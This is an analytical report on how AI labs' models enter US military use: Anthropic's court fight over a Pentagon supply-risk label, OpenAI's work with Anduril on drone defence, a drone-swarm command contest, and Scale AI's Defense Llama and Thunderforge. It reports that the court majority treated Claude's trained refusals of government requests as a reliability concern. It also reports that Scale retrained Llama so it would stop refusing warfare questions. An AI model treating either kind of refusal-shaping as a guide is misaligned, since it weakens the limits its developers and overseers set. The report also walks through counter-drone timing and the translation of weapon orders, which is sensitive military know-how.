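Lin doubted that officials feared sabotage, because they kept trying to work with Anthropic. Michael sent his "very close" email a day after the formal determination. In April, according to news reports cited in her ruling, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos, a new Anthropic model. The Pentagon could still remove Claude from Maven, since both sides agreed that it could choose its own suppliers.

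On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Neomi Rao, based the decision on what Anthropic does before it delivers a model. The company trains Claude to follow written principles, which it calls a constitution, and to refuse some tasks outright, such as making biological weapons. Katsas wrote that restrictions in the model had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In his account, the dispute over a military operation then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform "as needed and intended".

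By this reasoning, a lab can affect an operation without access to the deployed model, so Anthropic's evidence that it has no such access does not rebut the argument. The argument also applies to other labs, however. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, but GPT and Grok are black boxes too. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse some requests, and Scientific American reports that it hastily added limits on surveillance to its Pentagon deal after accepting the Pentagon's terms.

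The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. Katsas held that the Pentagon had promptly notified the company and given it a fair chance to contest the decision. He concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its support of AI regulation. Lin had weighed much of the same history and found that the company's criticism was the real reason.

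Karen LeCraft Henderson, the dissenting judge, read the 2018 law more narrowly. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) summarises her view that the law's history concerns hostile states, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The narrow reading seems closer to the law's purpose. Unlike a saboteur, who depends on concealment, a supplier who states a restriction in a contract gives the customer the information it needs to buy elsewhere.

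Thayer, who supports the Pentagon, also argues that officials who answer to the public should set the terms of war. Like his earlier argument about operational uncertainty, this is a better reason to replace a supplier than to designate it a security risk. The designation also affects the supplier's business with other contractors.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Former national security officials, including former defense secretary and CIA director Leon Panetta, supported the request, as did a group of Catholic theologians, Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports. The court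 had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

The government has meanwhile found another way to address its original fear. Constantin reports that a presidential memo in June barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying, without prior approval, a model the military depends on. The memo applies to every lab and does not require anyone to judge a company's loyalty, but it does not cover what a lab trains into a model before delivery, which was the majority's main concern.

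### Whose model, once there are several

Anthropic lost a customer through its refusal, but language models stayed in Maven. The Pentagon decided which suppliers were acceptable, and Palantir's software made it practical to switch suppliers. Google's departure from Project Maven had a similar result, although Google chose to leave, while Anthropic wanted to stay on its own terms.

The test does not show what would happen if a lab banned all help with target lists. Neither of Anthropic's limits covered Maven's known functions, so officers could do the same work under the new suppliers' terms as under the old ones. The Pentagon could replace a lab with such a ban too, but only if another capable lab accepted the work.

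The switch makes it harder to predict from Maven which lab's model will be used in combat. While Claude was the only frontier model on the classified network, an outsider who learned that officers had used a language model in Maven during an operation could be fairly confident it was Claude. With four suppliers, that information no longer identifies the lab.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that staff use a language model for ten tasks during an operation and are equally likely to choose any of the four suppliers each time. The chance that they use a particular supplier at least once is:

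1 − (3/4)^10 ≈ 0.94

There is then a 94% chance that a given lab's model supported the operation in some way, which is level 4, but only a 25% chance that it did a particular task, such as ranking the targets. In practice, officers would not choose each model equally often or independently, since one command may prefer Grok for everything, but the pattern would be similar. A lab whose model joins Maven should expect some combat use before long. To find out whose model helped choose a target, an investigator would need the record of which model the officer selected for that task.

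## OpenAI and Anduril: drone defence and drone control

OpenAI agreed to work with a weapons maker more than a year before its models entered Maven in 2026 as replacements for Claude. On 4 December 2024, 27 days after Palantir announced its agreement with Anthropic, Anduril announced that it would combine OpenAI's models with Lattice to defend troops against drones. Lattice is Anduril's software for linking sensors, drones and weapons and presenting their data to operators. A delay of a few seconds rarely matters in Maven, where a language model works on documents and plans. It matters more in drone defence, because an attack may be over in less than two minutes. The software that displays a model's answer may also aim the weapon.

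### What the companies agreed

In their joint release, carried in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership*, the companies said they would "explore" how advanced models could quickly combine urgent data, reduce operators' workload and give them a clearer view of their surroundings. The models would be trained on Anduril's library of data on drone threats and past operations. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) adds that OpenAI would use this data to train its own software for the anti-drone systems. OpenAI was offering to tailor its models to a military task more than Anthropic had announced for the general-purpose models it supplied to Palantir.

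The companies did not say which model they would use, where it would run or which military unit would test it. Albon reported that they also did not say whether any money was involved. Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?* suggested a link to a $100 million, three-year contract that Anduril had won the same week. Under that contract, the Pentagon's AI office was paying to make Lattice Mesh, Anduril's data-sharing network, available to every military service and combatant command. If Defense One was right, OpenAI was joining a product that already had funding to reach the whole military. But neither article establishes that the contract covered OpenAI's models.

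The agreement left room for work beyond drone defence. In their release, the companies wrote that they "will focus on" counter-drone systems, which does not exclude other work, and Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* called this an "initial focus". Munene's *OpenAI Joins Forces with Anduril to Boost US Drone Defense* reports that OpenAI's technology would not go into Anduril's other weapons, but the release contains no such promise. The release also lists "legacy manned platforms", meaning ordinary crewed aircraft, among the threats.

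### OpenAI's rules and its employees' objections

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "military and warfare", according to Quartz. The revised policy dropped those words but still barred users from harming themselves or others, including by developing or using weapons. OpenAI said at the time that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. AFP's *OpenAI to partner with military defense tech company* (2024) linked the change to the Anduril agreement, which came 11 months later.

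Even the revised policy may not permit the Anduril work, because shooting down a drone means using a weapon. OpenAI could argue that destroying an unmanned aircraft harms nobody and may save the people it was about to hit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar case, saying that the partnership would help protect American military personnel. If the aircraft had a pilot, OpenAI could not claim that destroying it harms nobody, and would have to argue instead that its model only informs the operator, who decides whether to fire.

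Within days, The Washington Post reported that some OpenAI employees had objected to the deal on an internal forum. They asked how the company could prevent its technology from being used against piloted aircraft, or stop the military from using it for other purposes. One thought the company was downplaying what it meant to do business with an arms manufacturer, while others supported the deal. Executives replied that the work covered only defensive systems.

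OpenAI replied by describing its intentions, although the employees had asked what it could enforce. Anthropic's later court evidence suggests they were right to ask, since a lab may be unable to see how soldiers use its model on a classified network. OpenAI may have negotiated better access to Anduril's systems, but the companies have not published their contract.

### A counter-drone engagement in 100 seconds

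Suppose an attack drone is flying towards a military base at 40 metres a second, or 144 kilometres an hour, and the base's radar first detects it 4 kilometres away. If nobody stops it, it arrives in:

4,000 metres ÷ 40 metres per second = 100 seconds

At the detection stage, the radar picks up a small moving object, or a radio receiver picks up the drone's control signal. A radio receiver may detect a drone without identifying its type, so defenders get more from combining it with radar and cameras (Cranny-Evans, 2024). A language model adds little at this stage, because signal-processing software is faster and built for the purpose.

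To *track* an object, software joins successive detections into a path and predicts where the object will be next, repeating the calculation many times a second. This step doesn't require a language model either.

In the classification step, a camera turns towards the object's predicted position. Image-recognition software and an operator try to tell whether it is a bird, a friendly drone or an attacker, and what it might be carrying. A model trained on Anduril's records could compare the object's speed, height and radio signal with those of earlier drones, and search flight plans and recent intelligence for an innocent explanation.

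The operator must decide whether to jam the drone's control link, launch an interceptor or keep watching. Jamming may fail against a drone that navigates by itself. A language model could summarise the evidence in two sentences and recommend one of these responses.

*Intercept.* An interceptor drone or missile flies to the predicted meeting point and corrects its course as the target moves. Sensors then check whether the attacker is still flying.

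The operator cannot use all 100 seconds. If the operator wants to stop the drone at least 1 kilometre from the base, and the interceptor flies at 100 metres a second, it must launch within 65 seconds. The drone takes 75 seconds to cover the first 3 kilometres, and the interceptor takes 10 seconds to fly 1 kilometre. The margin shrinks quickly if the radar detects the drone later.

| Distance at detection | Time until arrival | Time left to launch |
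|---|---|---|
| 4 km | 100 seconds | 65 seconds |
| 2 km | 50 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 1.5 km | 37.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

If tracking the drone and pointing a camera at it takes 20 seconds, a crew that detects it at 4 kilometres has 45 seconds for everything else. That leaves enough time to wait five seconds for a model's summary, during which the drone travels 200 metres. If the crew detects the drone at 2 kilometres, it runs out of time before it can query the model.

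Steering the interceptor through a slow model would not work at either distance. When the two aircraft fly straight at each other, the gap closes at 140 metres a second, so with a model that takes two seconds to answer, it shrinks by 280 metres between corrections. Guidance software that updates 50 times a second makes a correction every 2.8 metres. A small model running on the interceptor could answer much faster than a large one in a distant data centre, but it would replace guidance software that already works. Nothing in the announcement suggests that OpenAI and Anduril planned to use a model this way.

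A model might help most when many drones attack at once. With 20 drones and 45 seconds, an operator has just over two seconds for each, so a ranked list of the most dangerous would be valuable, but the operator would have almost no time to check it. On the six-level scale, summarising the tracks during a real attack would be level 4 (support of a live operation) and ranking them for interception would be level 5. An Anduril spokesperson told Defense One that OpenAI's tools would help operators "assess drone threats more quickly and accurately", which could describe either task.

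A model trained on past engagements with small quadcopters may misjudge a new fixed-wing attack drone, much as Maven's image-recognition models performed poorly in snow in Ukraine. An enemy can change its drones faster than a lab can retrain the model and the military can approve it.

### Lattice succeeds, with no word of OpenAI

Two years after the announcement, neither company appears to have published test results or named a fielded product or customer for OpenAI's models in Lattice. There is also no known report of their use against a real drone. On public evidence, the agreement has not moved beyond level 1, an announcement.

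In October 2025 the US Army and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, chose Anduril as the winner of a competition for counter-drone fire control (Ames, 2025, *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities*). Fire control is the software that works out how to aim a weapon and when to fire it. The Army said it had evaluated the competitors in a realistic operational environment. OECD's *US Army Selects Anduril's AI Lattice Platform for Autonomous Counter-Drone Operations* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, describes a demonstration at Yuma, Arizona, in which Anduril's Lattice platform detected, tracked and neutralised drones autonomously.

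Both accounts describe Anduril's software, and neither mentions an OpenAI model. Anduril did not need one to sell Lattice. The Pentagon was already experimenting with Lattice in the Pacific and the Middle East when the OpenAI agreement became public, and Anduril had a separate $250 million contract for 500 of its Roadrunner counter-drone systems. If a base uses Lattice to shoot down a drone, that is combat use of Lattice, but counting it as combat use of GPT would require evidence that the base had an OpenAI model switched on and that someone used its output.

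The silence has several possible explanations. The companies had promised only to "explore" the idea, and they may have found that existing software classified drones well enough. A classified project could have gone further than the public record suggests. OpenAI also had a reason to avoid publicity after its employees complained, though Anduril would presumably have liked to advertise a success. The first seems most likely, because a language model could play only a modest role in the time available and many technology partnerships come to nothing.

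The agreement was a good sign of OpenAI's willingness to work on weapons systems, but a poor guide to which system would use its models. A prediction that it would lead to combat use within two years would now count as wrong. A broader prediction that OpenAI was heading for military work would have been more accurate, since its models did reach Maven by another route.

### A contest to command drone swarms by voice

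In 2026 the Pentagon asked industry for software much closer to weapon control. On 13 January, DIU (2026) announced a $100 million prize contest with the Navy and the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Contestants had to build an "orchestrator" that turns a commander's speech, text or touch into instructions for a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, the group's director, wanted people to give orders in "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" instead of clicking through menus.

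Companies had 12 days to apply. DIU divided the work into increasingly difficult sprints and said it would drop any company that failed one. Emil Michael, then also DIU's acting director, promised that those who performed well would "move immediately into follow-on contracts". The announcement did not name any contestants. It was far more explicit about its military purpose than the OpenAI-Anduril release.

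Citing anonymous sources, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI was working with two defence technology companies the Pentagon had selected. OpenAI's technology would turn a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions, but would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. DroneDJ (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, names Applied Intuition as the leader of one bid and calls OpenAI's part "mission control". An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would make sure its tools were used in line with its policies.

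Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI also entered the contest. Musk had earlier joined others in opposing "new tools for killing people". The reports mention no limit on xAI's role like the one on OpenAI's, and The Decoder contrasts the two roles.

Google got through the selection, but after an internal ethics review it told the government on 11 February that it would not continue (Bloomberg, *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing*, 2026). Google accepted "any lawful purpose" terms for Gemini the same year, so a lab can evidently agree to very broad terms and still refuse a particular weapons project.

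Anthropic also submitted a proposal, while arguing with the Pentagon over its own ban on fully autonomous weapons, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). The company presumably thought the ban allowed software that relays a person's orders. The bid suggests that Anthropic was willing to do some weapons work.

### How far translation can stay separate from control

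Suppose a commander says, "Send four drones to watch the bridge until dark, and stay away from the village." A language model would turn this into a structured order listing the number of drones, the place, the task, the end time and the forbidden area. Ordinary planning software would then assign individual drones, and each drone's autopilot would fly it. A delay of a few seconds matters much less than it would in steering an interceptor, because the drones keep flying themselves while the model works.

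DroneDJ points out that interference and limited bandwidth can cut drones off from their operator, so each drone must carry enough computing power to act partly on its own. This is why coordinating dozens of drones from a single spoken order is much harder than programming one to follow a fixed path.

The Decoder reports that several defence officials told Bloomberg they were worried about generative AI in weapons. They wanted to restrict it to translating commands and keep it from controlling how drones behave, which is roughly OpenAI's own limit. The limit is useful because it keeps an unpredictable model away from the flight controls, but translation can still affect which target is attacked. If the commander says "destroy the radar by the bridge" and there are two radars, either the commander has to clarify which one or the model has to pick. If the model picks, it has helped choose the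 target, even if it has no formal authority to do so.

OpenAI's limit also permits more than it appears to, because a model could still translate a commander's order into instructions that send an armed drone to attack. In a live operation, that would already be level 6 (weapon control), even though the commander chose to attack.

Small error rates add up in this kind of work. Assume that a model translates 99% of orders correctly, that errors are independent, and that a commander gives 50 orders during a mission. The chance of at least one wrong translation is:

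1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39

The software could read each order back or draw it on a map before the drones move. If the commander catches nine out of ten errors this way, the chance of an uncorrected error falls to about 5%. Requiring a separate confirmation for every attack would reduce the danger further but slow attacks down. Ordinary software could also reject any instruction from the model that would send a drone into a forbidden area.

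On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had advanced the programme but would publish the results only after the contest ended, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The report does not name a winner or mention any lab. It links the software to the Pentagon's plan to give combat units large numbers of cheap, expendable drones, which would be of limited use if each needed its own operator. There is no public evidence that a frontier model has commanded a swarm in combat.

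### Meta's headsets and Mistral's work with Helsing

In May 2025, Anduril and a second large AI developer, Meta, announced that they would build headsets for soldiers. Meta brought its display technology and AI models, and Anduril's Lattice software was to supply information about the battlefield. The companies said the work was privately funded. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, had sold his headset company Oculus to Meta (then Facebook) in 2014.

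A headset can show a soldier where friendly troops are or mark a drone that another unit has detected. This is decision support, but the soldier may be holding a rifle and have only a moment to react. A mistaken label could therefore lead to a shooting faster than a mistaken entry in Maven, where a target normally passes through several people. Most of these functions depend more on image recognition and good positioning data than on a language model, so evidence that soldiers had worn the headset in combat would not show that they had used Meta's language models.

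The French lab Mistral and the German defence company Helsing announced a partnership in February 2025. Helsing makes software for military aircraft and has supplied strike drones to Ukraine. The companies said they would develop vision-language-action models, which take in images and words and produce actions. A language model connected to Lattice might tell an operator that a vehicle is approaching, while a vision-language-action model on a drone could respond to an instruction to follow the vehicle by steering the drone.

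The technology in the Mistral-Helsing agreement was therefore closer to weapon control than the technology in OpenAI's agreement with Anduril. But Helsing's drones can work without Mistral's models, as Lattice can without OpenAI's, so the drones' use in Ukraine is not evidence that Mistral's models have been used in combat. Neither Mistral nor Helsing appears to have reported such use.

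## Scale AI: Defense Llama and Thunderforge

Meta's language models reached the US military through Scale AI, about six months before Meta's headset deal with Anduril. Alexandr Wang founded Scale in 2016 to prepare training data for AI developers. OODA Loop's *Scale AI announces multimillion-dollar defense deal* lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta among its customers. For military customers, Scale adapts other firms' models and offers them through Donovan, its platform for defence and intelligence staff.

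According to The Intercept (2024), Scale has had Air Force and Army contracts since 2020, and in 2023 it announced that its system was the first large language model on a classified network. The 18th Airborne Corps, which had earlier tested Maven for targeting, used the system. In February 2024 the Pentagon's AI office chose Scale to develop a way of testing language models for military planning, so the company was helping design tests for a kind of product it also sells.

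### Meta's exception for national security

On 4 November 2024, three days before Palantir announced its agreement with Anthropic, Meta opened its Llama models to American defence and intelligence agencies and their contractors. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) listed 14 partner companies, including Scale, Palantir, Anduril and Microsoft. Several of its examples were routine, such as summarising aircraft maintenance documents, but Scale was adapting Llama for "planning operations and identifying adversaries’ vulnerabilities".

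Llama is an open-weight model, like Nvidia's Nemotron, but Meta's licence restricts its use. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications" as well as espionage, and the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* repeats the ban. Deccan Herald reported that Meta made an exception for the US military, so the published policy alone is misleading. AIhub (2024) reported that the exception also covered agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Meta later extended access to allies elsewhere in Europe and Asia.

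Three days before Meta's announcement, Reuters had reported that Chinese researchers, some with ties to the People's Liberation Army, had used Llama 2 to build a military chatbot called ChatBIT. Its intended uses included intelligence analysis and command decision-making, according to GZERO Media. Meta's ban on military use had not stopped the researchers, but it had more force against American contractors, because Meta could sue them and they would not want to base a government product on a breach of licence.

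### How Scale adapted the model

Dan Tadross, then Scale's head of federal delivery, explained the work in DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024). Commercial models kept refusing questions about warfare, even on classified networks. Tadross said an officer in an exercise who was told "You should seek a diplomatic solution" would slam the laptop shut.

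Scale first used supervised fine-tuning, in which engineers show a model example questions with good answers and adjust its weights until its answers resemble the examples. The training data included military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policies on armed conflict and AI ethics. Scale then used human feedback to change the tone. Reviewers read the model's answers and supplied versions they preferred, based on the intelligence agencies' style guides.

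Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) advertises the model for planning military or intelligence operations and understanding an adversary's weaknesses. A planner might ask how an enemy would attack an American base, then explore ways to counter it. Scale also offered the model for use in command-and-control platforms. The company's product page, *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense*, lists "Target Analysis" as a use.

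Tadross said that some users in combatant commands and other military groups already had access, but would not name the units or networks. Defense Llama was therefore at level 2 of the six-level scale (availability on a military network) when it was announced. DefenseScoop also mentioned "operational use cases", which suggests level 3, analysis or planning. In military usage "operational" can mean everyday work, so the phrase does not show that Defense Llama was used in a live operation.

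### The question about a concrete building

Scale's website illustrated Defense Llama with a question about which guided bombs an F-35B could use to destroy a reinforced concrete building while minimising collateral damage. The model's answer suggested three bombs weighing between 500 and 2,000 pounds. The Intercept showed the answer to weapons and targeting specialists, who thought it close to useless.

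Trevor Ball, a former Army bomb disposal technician, found factual errors in the model's answer. For instance, it recommended a 500-pound penetrating bomb, which he said the United States does not have. He also objected that nobody could answer properly knowing only that the building was concrete. The question specified one family of bombs and the destruction of the building, which excluded the weapons planners generally choose to limit harm nearby. A competent colleague would have challenged the question, but the model answered it without objection.

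N.R. Jenzen-Jones, director of the consultancy Armament Research Services, thought the answer was most dangerous for a non-specialist to use, because they would be less likely to notice the errors. This is the most serious of the criticisms, because Tadross hoped the product would let fewer staff draw on more data and decide faster. A smaller staff may not include a weapons specialist to catch mistakes.

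Scale replied that the image only illustrated that a customised model can respond to military questions, and called it "ridiculous" to treat a hypothetical website example as the deployed model's output. It then added the caption "for demo purposes only". A live demonstration Scale gave DefenseScoop partly supports this reply. In it, the model answered a similar question by discussing the target's hardness, its distance from civilians and the time available, the kinds of details critics had found missing from the website's answer. But Scale chose that question, and neither example shows how often the model is wrong.

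Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, told The Intercept that, as of 2024, no American targeting unit was using a model like Defense Llama to choose weapons. Scale would not say whether any customer used Defense Llama that way.

### What changes when the lab publishes the weights

To supply Claude through Palantir, Anthropic had to agree to terms, train a version for classified work and deliver it. Scale could download Llama 3, retrain it and install it on a classified network without further action by Meta. Meta did cooperate, however, and its chief strategy officer praised the product in Scale's announcement.

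Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that the company has no access to users' prompts to a downloaded model or the model's responses. Anthropic's court evidence showed that it can see little more once Claude is running on a Pentagon system. The two companies differ more in what they can do before their models are in use.

| | Claude through Palantir | Llama through Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what the military version refuses | Anthropic | Scale |
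| Whether the lab can read users' prompts | No | No |
| Whether the lab must deliver the model | Yes | No, anyone can download it |
| How the lab could withhold a newer model | By declining to supply it | By not publishing its weights |

A dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon would therefore go differently with Meta. If Meta withdrew its exception, Scale would have a legal problem, but the model would still work and Scale could keep improving it. To keep a newer Llama from the military, Meta would have to withhold the weights from everyone or rely on its licence.

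A lab's model may also be used in combat without the lab signing a military contract or knowing about the use. The lab's announcements give little warning of this. Meta's permission covered 14 named partners and many government agencies at once, for work ranging from code generation to war planning. Meta's *Accelerating AI Adoption Across the Federal Government* (2025) describes a September 2025 arrangement under which the government made Llama available to all federal departments without separate negotiations. Llama 4's licence requires products built on it to display "Built with Llama" prominently, but outsiders cannot see that notice on a classified screen. For an open-weight model, an integrator's product announcements and contracts are more informative than anything the lab signs.

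### Thunderforge: from an order to a plan

In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit gave Scale the lead contract for Thunderforge, a prototype for planning military campaigns. According to Scale AI's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025), Scale would build the AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps. Anduril would connect them to the modelling and simulation tools in its Lattice software. Microsoft would provide "state of the art LLM technology". Scale did not name a model, but it may have meant OpenAI's GPT, which Microsoft sells to the military.

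Thunderforge's first users were to be Indo-Pacific Command, which would direct a war with China, and European Command. Defense One (2025) reports that the system would help them develop campaigns, allocate resources across a region, and make strategic assessments. These tasks come well before anyone picks a particular target.

Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (2026), a paper for European governments, explains why planners might want such a system. A plan for a whole theatre of war can take up to two years to write, and much of it may become irrelevant once the enemy moves. Simulations could show which parts still work, but they need specialists and take days or weeks, so staffs often skip them in a crisis. One of the paper's scenarios is a Baltic crisis in which cyberattacks hit Lithuanian logistics and port availability changes by the hour.

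Suppose a commander in that crisis orders staff to move a brigade to Lithuania within ten days. An officer enters the order in ordinary language. AI agents collect facts, such as which ships and trains are free, and draft two courses of action, one by sea and one by rail.

Next, the agents send both drafts to a simulator. After each batch of runs they read the results, change an assumption and run the simulation again. They might close the port on day three, for example, or remove half the trains. In invented figures, the sea route succeeds 90% of the time if the port stays open and 20% if it closes, while the rail route succeeds 70% of the time either way. If the port has a 10% chance of closing, the sea route's overall chance of success is:

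0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.83

The sea route therefore looks better, with a success rate of 83% against 70% for rail. But rail is better if the chance of the port closing is above about 29%. At 40%, for example, the sea route's success rate falls to 62%. A thousand runs would estimate the 83% to within about two percentage points, but more runs can't show how likely the port is to close. That number has to come from intelligence or judgement, and an officer who sees only the final percentages may not notice how much they depend on it.

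Finally, the staff compare the options and the commander chooses one. Scale promised in 2025 that the agents would always work under human oversight, and its European paper makes explicit human authorisation an "immutable requirement" for targeting. Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026), written for an American audience six months before the European paper, is less cautious. It argues that keeping humans "in the loop" stalls action, that commanders should move to supervising "on the loop", and that some systems may need full autonomy for extended periods when the enemy jams communications. The two papers are compatible if the autonomous systems do not choose targets, but the American paper does not exclude target selection from its argument for autonomy.

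The European paper also concedes that an agent can do harm without giving a wrong answer, by directing attention to some options and shortening the discussion. In the Lithuanian example, the staff might never consider an airlift because the agents did not draft one.

### The 36% result and the $500 million ceiling

Scale's accounts of Thunderforge's progress are hard to reconcile. In January 2026 it called agentic planning an early prototype programme. In its July paper, Scale writes that planning systems "are being developed" through the Defense Innovation Unit, but also that agentic systems are "already working in U.S. combatant commands". Both statements may be true if some officers are using a pilot version while engineers continue to develop it.

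By autumn, Scale AI was advertising that AI agents cut strategic and operational planning time by 36%. Its sponsored page on Defense One's website, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, also promises "real-world results" from both commands. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a Breaking Defense item about the same Scale publication, attributes the figure to tests by an unnamed defence research organisation. In those tests, planning teams with the agents completed mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with work of equal or better quality.

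A comparison with control groups is better evidence than Palantir offered for its claim of a thousandfold saving in labour, and the smaller gain is more believable. But mission analysis, in which staff work out what an order requires, is only one stage of planning. If it took a quarter of the total time, a 36% saving there would shorten planning as a whole by 9%. The summary omits the number of teams and how the testers judged quality.

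Scale's business with the Pentagon has grown faster than the public evidence for its products. *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million* (Harris, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI office signed an agreement worth up to $100 million in September 2025 and raised the ceiling to $500 million in May 2026. Any part of the department can order from Scale under the agreement without a new competition, and parts of the Army, Navy and Marine Corps have done so. Scale's products are available on unclassified, secret and top secret networks. The ceiling is the most the Pentagon can spend, so it does not show how much Scale has sold or how much of that involves language models.

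Some of Scale's work is closer to weapons than Thunderforge is. Under the same agreement, Scale labels images to train software that helps recognise targets, the task Project Maven started with. Janes reports that BAE Systems plans to integrate Scale's AI tools with combat vehicles. Neither use requires Llama or any other frontier model.

Meta was already among Scale's investors in 2024, according to The Intercept. In June 2025 it took a 49% stake in Scale in a $14 billion deal and hired Wang as its chief AI officer. Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025) reports that Scale laid off staff the next month and that big partners were pulling back, after which the new chief executive turned the company towards AI applications, especially for government. The investment did not visibly hurt Scale's defence business, and the loss of commercial partners may have made that business more important.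 Meta stands to gain from Scale's military sales even when the product runs on another lab's model. But the investment is not evidence that the military uses Llama more, and Scale's January 2026 paper recommends mixing models from several sources.

### Why combat use would be hard to see

There is no known public evidence that anyone has used Defense Llama or Thunderforge to support a live operation. On the public record, Defense Llama has reached level 2 and probably level 3. Thunderforge has reached level 3 if Scale's "real-world results" include actual planning, and level 2 if they come only from tests.

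One reason may be that neither of Thunderforge's first two customers led the main American operations of 2026. Central Command ran the war with Iran, and Venezuela falls under Southern Command. If the system stayed where the Pentagon first sent it, it had little chance to support combat, however well it worked.

Secrecy is the other reason. Planning tools produce documents on classified networks, which reporters can't photograph as they can a bomb crater. The officer who briefs a plan may not mention that an agent drafted part of it, and colleagues who know that the headquarters used Donovan may not know which model was selected. Even uses that the military is willing to discuss can take months to become public. *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) described AI tools that specialists built with Transportation Command's staff during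 the war with Iran. It appeared in November, almost seven months after the 38 days of bombing ended, and drew on an interview the command had chosen to give.

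## Microsoft, Google and Amazon: models sold through military cloud services

Integrators usually announce which labs they work with, if only to attract customers, but cloud providers have less reason to. A military unit that already rents cloud computing can start using a new model from the provider's catalogue without anyone signing or announcing a deal. In the best-documented case, Israel's military used OpenAI's models heavily through Microsoft's cloud after October 2023, although OpenAI said it had no partnership with that military.

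### From a cloud contract to a language model

The Pentagon buys cloud computing from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle through the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a contract worth up to $9 billion. Microsoft lists it among several existing contracts that agencies can use to buy Azure, its cloud service. These contracts cover computing in general, so a customer that wants a language model does not need a new contract.

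Suppose a headquarters already stores its reports on Azure, and Microsoft adds an OpenAI model to the catalogue for that cloud. An administrator selects the model and receives a private address to which the headquarters' programs can send prompts. Microsoft sells the model through the headquarters' Azure subscription, so the charges go on the existing bill, and Microsoft also provides the support. OpenAI signs no contract with the headquarters and may not know that the headquarters is using its model.

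Microsoft's registration form, *Request access to Azure OpenAI Service for Azure Government Cloud*, required government customers to register every use and permitted only uses on the company's list. The completed forms would reveal a lot about how the military plans to use these models, but outsiders cannot see the forms.

The public catalogue reveals much less. In July 2025 Microsoft offered GPT-4o and o3-mini on Azure Government, its cloud for unclassified work up to Level 5. By April 2026 it had added GPT-5.1. In September 2026, Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026) announced three versions of GPT-5.6 and a service for building AI agents, which could "assist with planning and operations". Azure Government also serves state, local and tribal governments, so those operations may be military or civilian.

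### OpenAI's models on classified clouds

Microsoft began selling GPT-4 to defence customers in June 2023, according to The Intercept's *U.S. Military Makes First Confirmed OpenAI Purchase for War-Fighting Forces* (2024). At first Microsoft ran the model only in its commercial cloud and sent government users' prompts there over an encrypted connection. Fortune (2024) reported that by May 2024 Microsoft had installed a GPT-4 model for the intelligence agencies on a cloud with no internet connection. The service still needed official approval for top secret work. Microsoft (2025) announced that approval in January 2025, and clearance for secret data followed in February.

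Microsoft itself also promoted military uses of OpenAI's technology. By April 2024 it had pitched the image generator DALL-E to the Pentagon for command-and-control software. In August 2024 it joined Palantir to offer GPT-4 and other services to defence and intelligence agencies in classified environments. Fortune (2024) lists Microsoft, Palantir and the agencies as the partners, but not OpenAI, and notes that a lab's work may be hidden behind the main contractor.

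Anyone tracking only the deals OpenAI signed would have missed this agreement, which came three months before Palantir announced one with Anthropic. Palantir then became an early user of OpenAI's models on Microsoft's secret and top secret clouds, according to *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (Phillips, 2025).

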